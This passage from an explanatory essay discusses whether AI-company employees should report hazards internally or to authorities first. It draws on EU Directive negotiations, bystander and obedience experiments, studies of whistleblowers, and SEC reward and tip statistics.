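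Several governments wanted to keep the requirement to report internally first. Virginie Rozière, who led the negotiations for the European Parliament, named France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria, according to Agence Europe's *Virginie Rozière points finger at attitude of several Member States*. Eurocadres, a trade union body for professionals and managers, helped gather more than 100,000 signatures in 29 days against compulsory internal reporting, and handed over the petition on 4 March 2019.

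Parliament's position prevailed in the final talks. The European Union (2019) negotiating table marks each of the governments' conditions for going to an authority as "Not maintained", and the new wording let people report to an authority directly or after using the internal channel. The final Directive requires member states to encourage internal reporting where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the reporter judges that there is no risk of retaliation.

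Although Parliament loosened some other rules, the final text is stricter than the 2018 draft about going public. The draft would have let an employee go public after an internal report alone had failed, but the final text normally requires her to report to an authority first.

### The case for telling the company first

The company can usually act fastest. A manager can pause a test the same afternoon, while an authority has seven days just to acknowledge the report. The company's engineers also know the system and can tell whether a strange log entry comes from the model or from a faulty sensor. An official would have to ask the company for the records and then learn to read them.

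Internal reporting would also spare authorities many mistaken reports. In the first section's example, 980 of the engineer's 1,140 alarms were false. If all 1,140 went to the three people who receive reports at the AI Office, each person would have 380 to read. Colleagues could explain many of the false alarms in a few minutes, leaving officials more time for the real hazards.

Confidentiality matters too, because someone could steal any extra copy of a report on a model's weaknesses. The company and the employees named in a report should also have a chance to correct a mistake before an outsider accuses them. The governments argued that requiring internal reports first would prevent "unjustified reputational damage from public disclosure". This is a strong reason to restrict what staff tell newspapers, but a weaker reason to restrict what they tell authorities, which must protect the identity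 of the people accused.

A requirement might also improve the companies' own channels, since staff would have to use them. Riesco, in *Strengthening Internal Reporting Channels for AI Whistleblowers*, argues that these channels work as an early-warning system and are among the most cost-effective ways to manage risk. The draft's exceptions partly answer the objection that some companies cannot be trusted. The governments' version would have gone further by letting an employee go directly to an authority if she reasonably believed that there was a high risk of retaliation or that the company was unlikely to fix the problem.

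### The case for leaving the choice to the employee

The person who receives an internal report may have made the decision it criticises. The executives who told OpenAI's staff that tests had to move as fast as possible were poorly placed to judge whether they were moving too fast. An impartial compliance officer would help, but also works for the company and may not be able to overrule the executives.

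An internal report also warns anyone who wants to hide the evidence. A manager could delete test logs, or let an automatic system delete them on schedule. By the time an authority asks for the records, the engineer's account of what she saw may be the only evidence left.

Even if the company behaves well, the engineer loses her anonymity by complaining internally. If an inspector arrives a month later, her managers will guess who called him, as BART's managers guessed who had gone to the board. The National Whistleblower Center opposed the requirement to report internally first because it would interfere with employees' right to report suspected crimes confidentially, according to Whistleblowers Blog.

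Exceptions would not fully solve these problems, because the engineer would have to judge before reporting whether one applied. Greens/EFA objected in *Breakthrough for whistleblowers as EU institutions agree on new law* that the exceptions were unclear. If a court later decided that her company's channel would have worked, she could lose her protection even though her warning was right. A cautious employee might then report internally against her better judgement, or say nothing.

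The best argument for letting staff choose where to report is that mistakes do less harm than under an internal-first rule. If an employee goes to an authority unnecessarily, officials lose some time and the company may lose a few days in which it could have fixed the fault. If an internal-first rule is in force and she wrongly thinks an exception applies, she may lose her job without a remedy. Since most whistleblowers report internally anyway, the rule would mainly affect people who had a reason to avoid their company's channel.

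Letting staff choose where to report may also improve internal channels more than requiring them to report internally first. AIWI argues that a strong external channel encourages companies to make their own channels safer and more independent. A company has more reason to earn its staff's trust if they can go elsewhere first.

Speed is still a good reason to tell the company when a system is doing harm and the employee trusts her manager. The Directive lets her report to the company and an authority on the same day, so the manager can stop the test that afternoon and the authority can ask for the logs before anyone deletes them.

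## What studies show about who reports and what happens next

The right to report to a company and an authority on the same day helps only employees who decide to report. Psychologists have studied that decision in experiments, where they can change one circumstance at a time and count who speaks up. Most participants were students with little to lose. Field studies follow real employees, but researchers usually find them because they became famous, went to court or won a reward.

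### Smoke in a waiting room

In an experiment published in 1968, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked male students to fill in a questionnaire, then let smoke into the room through a wall vent. Of the 24 students who sat alone, 18 (75%) reported the smoke within six minutes. Another ten each sat with two of the researchers' assistants, who noticed the smoke, shrugged and went on writing. Only one of these ten students reported it.

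Latané and Darley also tested ordinary students in eight groups of three, and someone reported the smoke in three of the groups (38%). If each student had independently had a 75% chance of reporting it, someone would have done so in 98% of groups. We would expect a rate of 38% if each student had only about a one in seven chance. Most of those who stayed silent had decided that the smoke was harmless, perhaps steam or vapour from the air conditioning. They saw the others sitting calmly and took this as a sign that nothing was wrong.

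FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, an open-science textbook chapter, gives Latané and Darley's two explanations for why bystanders may not act. People feel less responsible when others could act, and uncertain people hold back when those around them do nothing. If six engineers see a strange log entry and nobody mentions it at the next meeting, each may wrongly assume that the others understand it.

The bystander effect has held up well in later research, though not in every kind of emergency. In *The Bystander-Effect*, Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) combined the results of earlier studies, with 105 independent effects by the count in *Encouraging bystander helping behaviour in a violent incident*. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* says their analysis found no such effect in violent or dangerous emergencies, where other people's presence can even make someone more likely to step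 in. It also cites security camera footage from three countries, in which someone intervened in nine out of ten incidents. Even if each person in a crowd of 15 had only a one in seven chance of acting, and decided independently, at least one would act about 90% of the time.

The smoke experiment is therefore a better guide to ambiguous faults than to obvious disasters. The students were also strangers with six minutes to decide, and they risked only embarrassment by reporting. Engineers have more time and can ask one another questions, but their employer can punish them for it. A manager can reduce the effect with little effort by making one named person responsible for explaining each anomaly, and by asking people to write down their opinions before they hear anyone else's.

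### What people predict and what they do

Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange tested reporting more directly in a 2012 study in Amsterdam. An experimenter told 149 students about a sensory deprivation study in which the volunteers had panicked and some had hallucinated. He wanted to repeat it on students, and asked each participant to write an enthusiastic message persuading friends to take part, without mentioning the harm. He then left the participant alone for seven minutes in a room with a mailbox and forms for reporting his research anonymously to an ethics committee.

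77% of the students wrote the message and reported nothing, 14% refused to write it, and 9% reported him. When the researchers described the situation to 138 other students, 65% predicted that they would report him and fewer than 4% predicted that they would obey. They thought that 37% of students at their university would report him.

Nine of the 14 students who reported the experimenter had also written the message he asked for, so they would have looked obedient to an observer. At a company, too, someone who complains anonymously may appear to be going along with the project. The researchers found no significant personality differences between those who obeyed, refused and reported, but with only 14 reporters they could easily have missed one.

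*On the dynamics of disobedience* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2017) used a similar set-up with 600 students in Palermo, but measured only refusal. Of the students who read a description of the situation, 86% predicted that they would refuse, but only 21% of those who faced the experimenter did. Part of the gap may arise because asking people what they would do hints that something is wrong. The gap has appeared in two countries, while the 9% reporting rate comes from one experiment. Obedience also depends heavily on the task. In *Defying unjust authority* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2010), only 30% of participants kept following orders to insult another person.

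The Palermo experiment also tested what makes refusal easier, with 100 students in each condition:

| What the student experienced | Share who refused |
|---|---|
| The request alone | 21% |
| News that the previous student had refused | 26% |
| An earlier unethical request from someone else, which the student had refused | 42% |
| A second, burdensome demand from the experimenter | 59% |
| Two other students in the room who openly refused | 76% |

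The difference between 21% and 26% could easily be due to chance. An engineer with doubts may therefore get much more support from a colleague who objects in the same meeting than from hearing that someone objected last month. Some students admitted they had just followed the two who refused, so group pressure could also lead people into a bad decision.

The percentages probably don't apply to a technical workplace. Reporting was easier for the students than for an engineer with an unexplained log, because they had no career at stake and the experimenter told them about the harm. But they also had only minutes to think and no professional duty to protect anyone, which made reporting less likely. The gap between predicted and actual behaviour is more likely to apply. A company that asks staff whether they would report a danger should expect more of them to say yes than would actually do it.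 It would learn more by asking whether they have seen a danger and what they did.

A 2012 workplace study by Marcia Miceli, Janet Near and colleagues also points to the influence of co-workers. According to a British Psychological Society summary, they advise employers to teach staff how much evidence they need before speaking out, discourage co-workers from dismissing concerns, and help staff feel they have some leverage.

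### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker randomly selected 30 cases from lists of notable whistleblowers published by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Beri used interviews, news reports and academic work to record 58 facts about each case. Where the sources did not settle a question, the paper gives a range instead of a single figure.

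Half of the 30 people made their first report inside the organisation, and at least 83% eventually reported to someone outside it. Between 57% and 67% faced retaliation, most often harassment (27–37%) or unjust dismissal (20–30%), and at least four people received death threats. Reporting harmed the careers of 43–57% but helped those of 17–30%. At least 12 people (40%) had doubted that anyone would act on their report, though the evidence on this was clear for only 17.

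Reporting wrongdoing often did not prevent more of it at the same organisation. At least 67% of the cases involved an organisation that had already had a whistleblower, and at least 53% involved one that later had another. Some repetition is unsurprising because most of these organisations had more than 10,000 employees.

Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample is small and biased towards famous people whose reports had an effect. It leaves out people whose reports failed and those who stayed silent. This could greatly distort the figure for retaliation. Suppose employers punish 200 of every 1,000 people who report, and 8% of those they punish become famous, compared with 1% of the rest. The famous group would then include 16 people who were punished and eight who were not, giving a retaliation rate of 67% when the true rate is 20%. Even in an unbiased sample of 30, a figure of 50% would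 have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

Aaron Kesselheim, David Studdert and Michelle Mello (2010) interviewed 26 whistleblowers, 22 of them company insiders, who had brought fraud cases against drug companies. The law they used pays whistleblowers 15–25% of the money recovered, but the interviewees named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives, according to Beri and Baker. Half reported stress-related health problems, such as panic attacks and insomnia.

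People have reason to describe their own motives generously, so Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case. They still judged that at least 87% of the 30 reporters they studied had a moral motive, and that at least a third also had a grudge. A manager who discovers a grudge has learned little about the fault, and can still check the log to confirm it or rule it out.

### Why the figures for internal reports differ

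Other samples suggest that well over half of whistleblowers tell their employer. Several of the figures come from people the SEC rewarded, and it pays only for original information that leads to penalties of more than $1 million.

| Sample | Share | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Beri and Baker's 30 well-known cases | 15 of 30 | The first report went to someone inside |
| Kesselheim and colleagues' drug company insiders | 18 of 22 | The person first tried to fix the problem internally |
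| People rewarded by the SEC in the 2019 financial year | 7 of 8 | The person told the company, perhaps not first |
| People rewarded by the SEC, as reported in 2015 | About 80% | The person told the company or knew that it was already aware |
| Six named AI and technology whistleblowers | 6 of 6 | The person tried internal channels first |

The 2019 figure comes from the SEC (2020). The wider definition used for the 80% comes from Crowell & Moring's *2015 SEC Whistleblower Report Highlights Successes and Trends* (2015). The 80% includes an employee who says nothing to her manager because she knows he has already seen the problem, though she would not be an internal reporter in Beri and Baker's data. AIWI collected the six technology cases and found that some change at the company followed each one.

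The samples also contain different people. Beri and Baker included two or three outsiders, who had no internal channel to use, but leaving them out raises the share only from 50% to about 55%. A fifth of their cases came from intelligence agencies, where whistleblowers often become famous by leaking to the press. The SEC's recipients had mostly reported financial misconduct, and the agency may pay more to those who used their company's reporting system, which encourages people to report internally and to mention it when they claim a reward. More recent comparisons are difficult because, according to *Going Darker*, the SEC left the internal-reporting figure out of its 2022 report after publishing it for years.

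All five samples leave out employees whose managers listened and fixed the fault, because those employees had no reason to go to an authority, a court or a newspaper. The samples therefore cannot show how often internal reporting works.

Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) came closer to measuring this with records from a large provider of company hotlines. They found that companies whose staff made more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them. The reports may have let managers fix problems early, or well-run companies may both earn their staff's trust and get into less trouble. Many hotline reports also concern workplace disputes rather than dangerous products. Still, the result suggests that a board should not take an unused hotline as a good sign.

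### What AI companies' staff have said

There is little direct evidence from AI companies. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* (2025) quotes an anonymous survey of AI staff without giving numbers. One respondent thought telling journalists anonymously might be the most effective way to raise an urgent concern, but would have preferred a more direct and structured channel. Another had not known of any government channel and believed using one would have breached a confidentiality agreement.

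These answers show that some employees misunderstand their rights or distrust the available channels, but not how many. AIWI has since opened an anonymous survey to staff at six frontier developers and plans to publish a report that won't rank the companies. To interpret the results, readers will need to know how many employees received the invitation and how many had seen something they considered dangerous.

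### Paying people who report

Beri and Baker propose a government office that would receive and investigate reports about the whole AI industry and reward people whose information leads to a penalty. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalty. Because an AI engineer who reports may give up an unusually well-paid career, they suggest a higher share for AI unless the penalties are very large. The reward should always be smaller than the penalty. Otherwise an employee and her company could agree to break the law, pay the fine, collect the larger reward and split the difference.

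Suppose an engineer earns $557,000 a year, the self-reported median at Anthropic, and has a 25% chance of losing a year's pay if she reports. Her expected loss is about $139,000. If her report has a 20% chance of leading to a fine and she would receive 30% of it, the fine must exceed $2.3 million for her expected reward to cover that loss. At SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million, her expected reward would be $60,000.

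A reward set as a share of a fine also pays nothing if the company has broken no law, or if it fixes the fault before it can be fined. An office could instead pay a fixed sum for a warning that leads to an important repair. Officials would then have to judge how serious the danger had been, which is harder than calculating a percentage.

The 30 cases provide little evidence on whether rewards work, because only four of the whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them. Beri and Baker rely more on Niklas Wallmeier's 2023 review of experiments, which found that rewards make people more likely to report. They also cite the SEC's record. The agency awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people between 2011 and September 2024, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024).

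Payment might weaken people's moral reasons for reporting. An engineer who would have spoken up out of duty might hesitate if colleagues could accuse her of doing it for money. Wallmeier found conflicting evidence on this. The drug company whistleblowers still gave moral reasons when large sums were available, but that sample would not have included people put off by the money. An office could reduce the problem by letting people decline a reward or give it to charity.

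Rewards might also tempt someone to delay reporting while a violation, and the likely fine, grows, which would be especially harmful with a dangerous AI system. The SEC reduces awards for unreasonable delay. It did so eight times in the 2025 financial year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), and reduced four other awards because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. These rules reduce the incentive to wait but cannot remove it, since officials may not know when the employee first noticed the fault.

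Beri and Baker say auditors may need smaller rewards or none, because finding violations is already their job. They also warn that companies might cite very generous rewards as a reason to resist audits if Congress introduced them all at once, and suggest expanding the programme gradually instead.

### Anonymity and independent advice

Only four of the 30 whistleblowers sought anonymity, and two of those four were later exposed. Beri and Baker think the number is low largely because these are famous cases, and an anonymous source makes a less memorable news story. Stress may also have kept some people from planning carefully. Others may have wanted publicity for protection, because an employer that dismisses a well-known critic has to explain itself in public.

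The Amsterdam experiment is a better reason to offer anonymity, because most of the students who reported did so without openly defying the experimenter. Beri and Baker want to let people report through a lawyer or an anonymous website, with strong security to protect their names. The office would also have to be careful about what it published. The SEC removes the case name and usually the percentage paid from its award orders, because someone could combine these details to identify the whistleblower.

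An employee may also need advice before she reports. The SEC's hotline staff returned more than 3,000 calls in the 2024 financial year, but they do not give legal advice. Beri and Baker suggest an advisory body that could tell an employee whether she has reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred. They would place it within the whistleblower office, but it would be safer to keep it separate from the investigators. An employee could then discuss a doubtful case without starting an investigation, and her adviser would have no incentive to increase the number of reports.

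### Sorting 25,000 tips

The most common objection to rewards is that they attract false reports. Beri and Baker reply that the problem depends on how often those reports succeed. Suppose the fine for a violation is $10 million, and companies that break the rule have a 50% chance of paying it. If companies that obey never pay, obeying saves them $5 million on average. If false reports lead to fines for 20% of obedient companies, obeying saves only $3 million, and some companies will decide obeying is no longer worth the cost. Careful investigators can prevent this by rejecting false reports, though they still have to read them.

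The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 people, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024). The SEC said that two people had sent more than 14,000 of the tips. Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?* points out that everyone else sent about 11,000, roughly the same as the year before. In 2025 the SEC received about 27,000 tips, around 12,000 of them from the same two people, so tips from everyone else rose to about 15,000.

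Dividing 47 by 24,980 does not show that 99.8% of the tips were false. Investigations take time, so many of the 47 people had probably sent their information in earlier years. A true tip also earns nothing if the penalty is $1 million or less, if the SEC already had the information, or if the whistleblower never applies for a reward. In 2025 one whistleblower saved investigators a lot of time by explaining complicated transactions and identifying witnesses, but received no payment because the SEC had not collected any money from the offender. Beri and Baker refer to tens of thousands of "unhelpful" tips a year, which these figures do not establish.

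The SEC's whistleblower office had about 30 people in September 2024, including contractors, or one for every 830 tips. That ratio doesn't measure their workload, because much of the office's work is assessing claims for rewards, and other SEC staff investigate the cases. An office for AI reports would probably receive fewer tips, but each could take longer to check if investigators had to reproduce a model's behaviour. The office could group messages from repeat senders and prioritise dangers that might soon become irreversible. Someone should still read each new message from a repeat sender, since one may be right.

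Slow investigations can seriously harm the people who report. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* describes the case of John Barnett, who reported safety problems at Boeing and complained of retaliation. The Department of Labor's investigation took nearly four years. He began giving sworn evidence three years after that, and died by suicide before he had finished. The Senate's AI bill would let an employee go to court instead of waiting so long.

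An office with enough staff could also connect reports from people who do not know about one another. After the death of another Boeing whistleblower, Joshua Dean, ten more employees came forward publicly. Each had seen safety hazards, but none had known about the others, so Boeing could dismiss their complaints one at a time.
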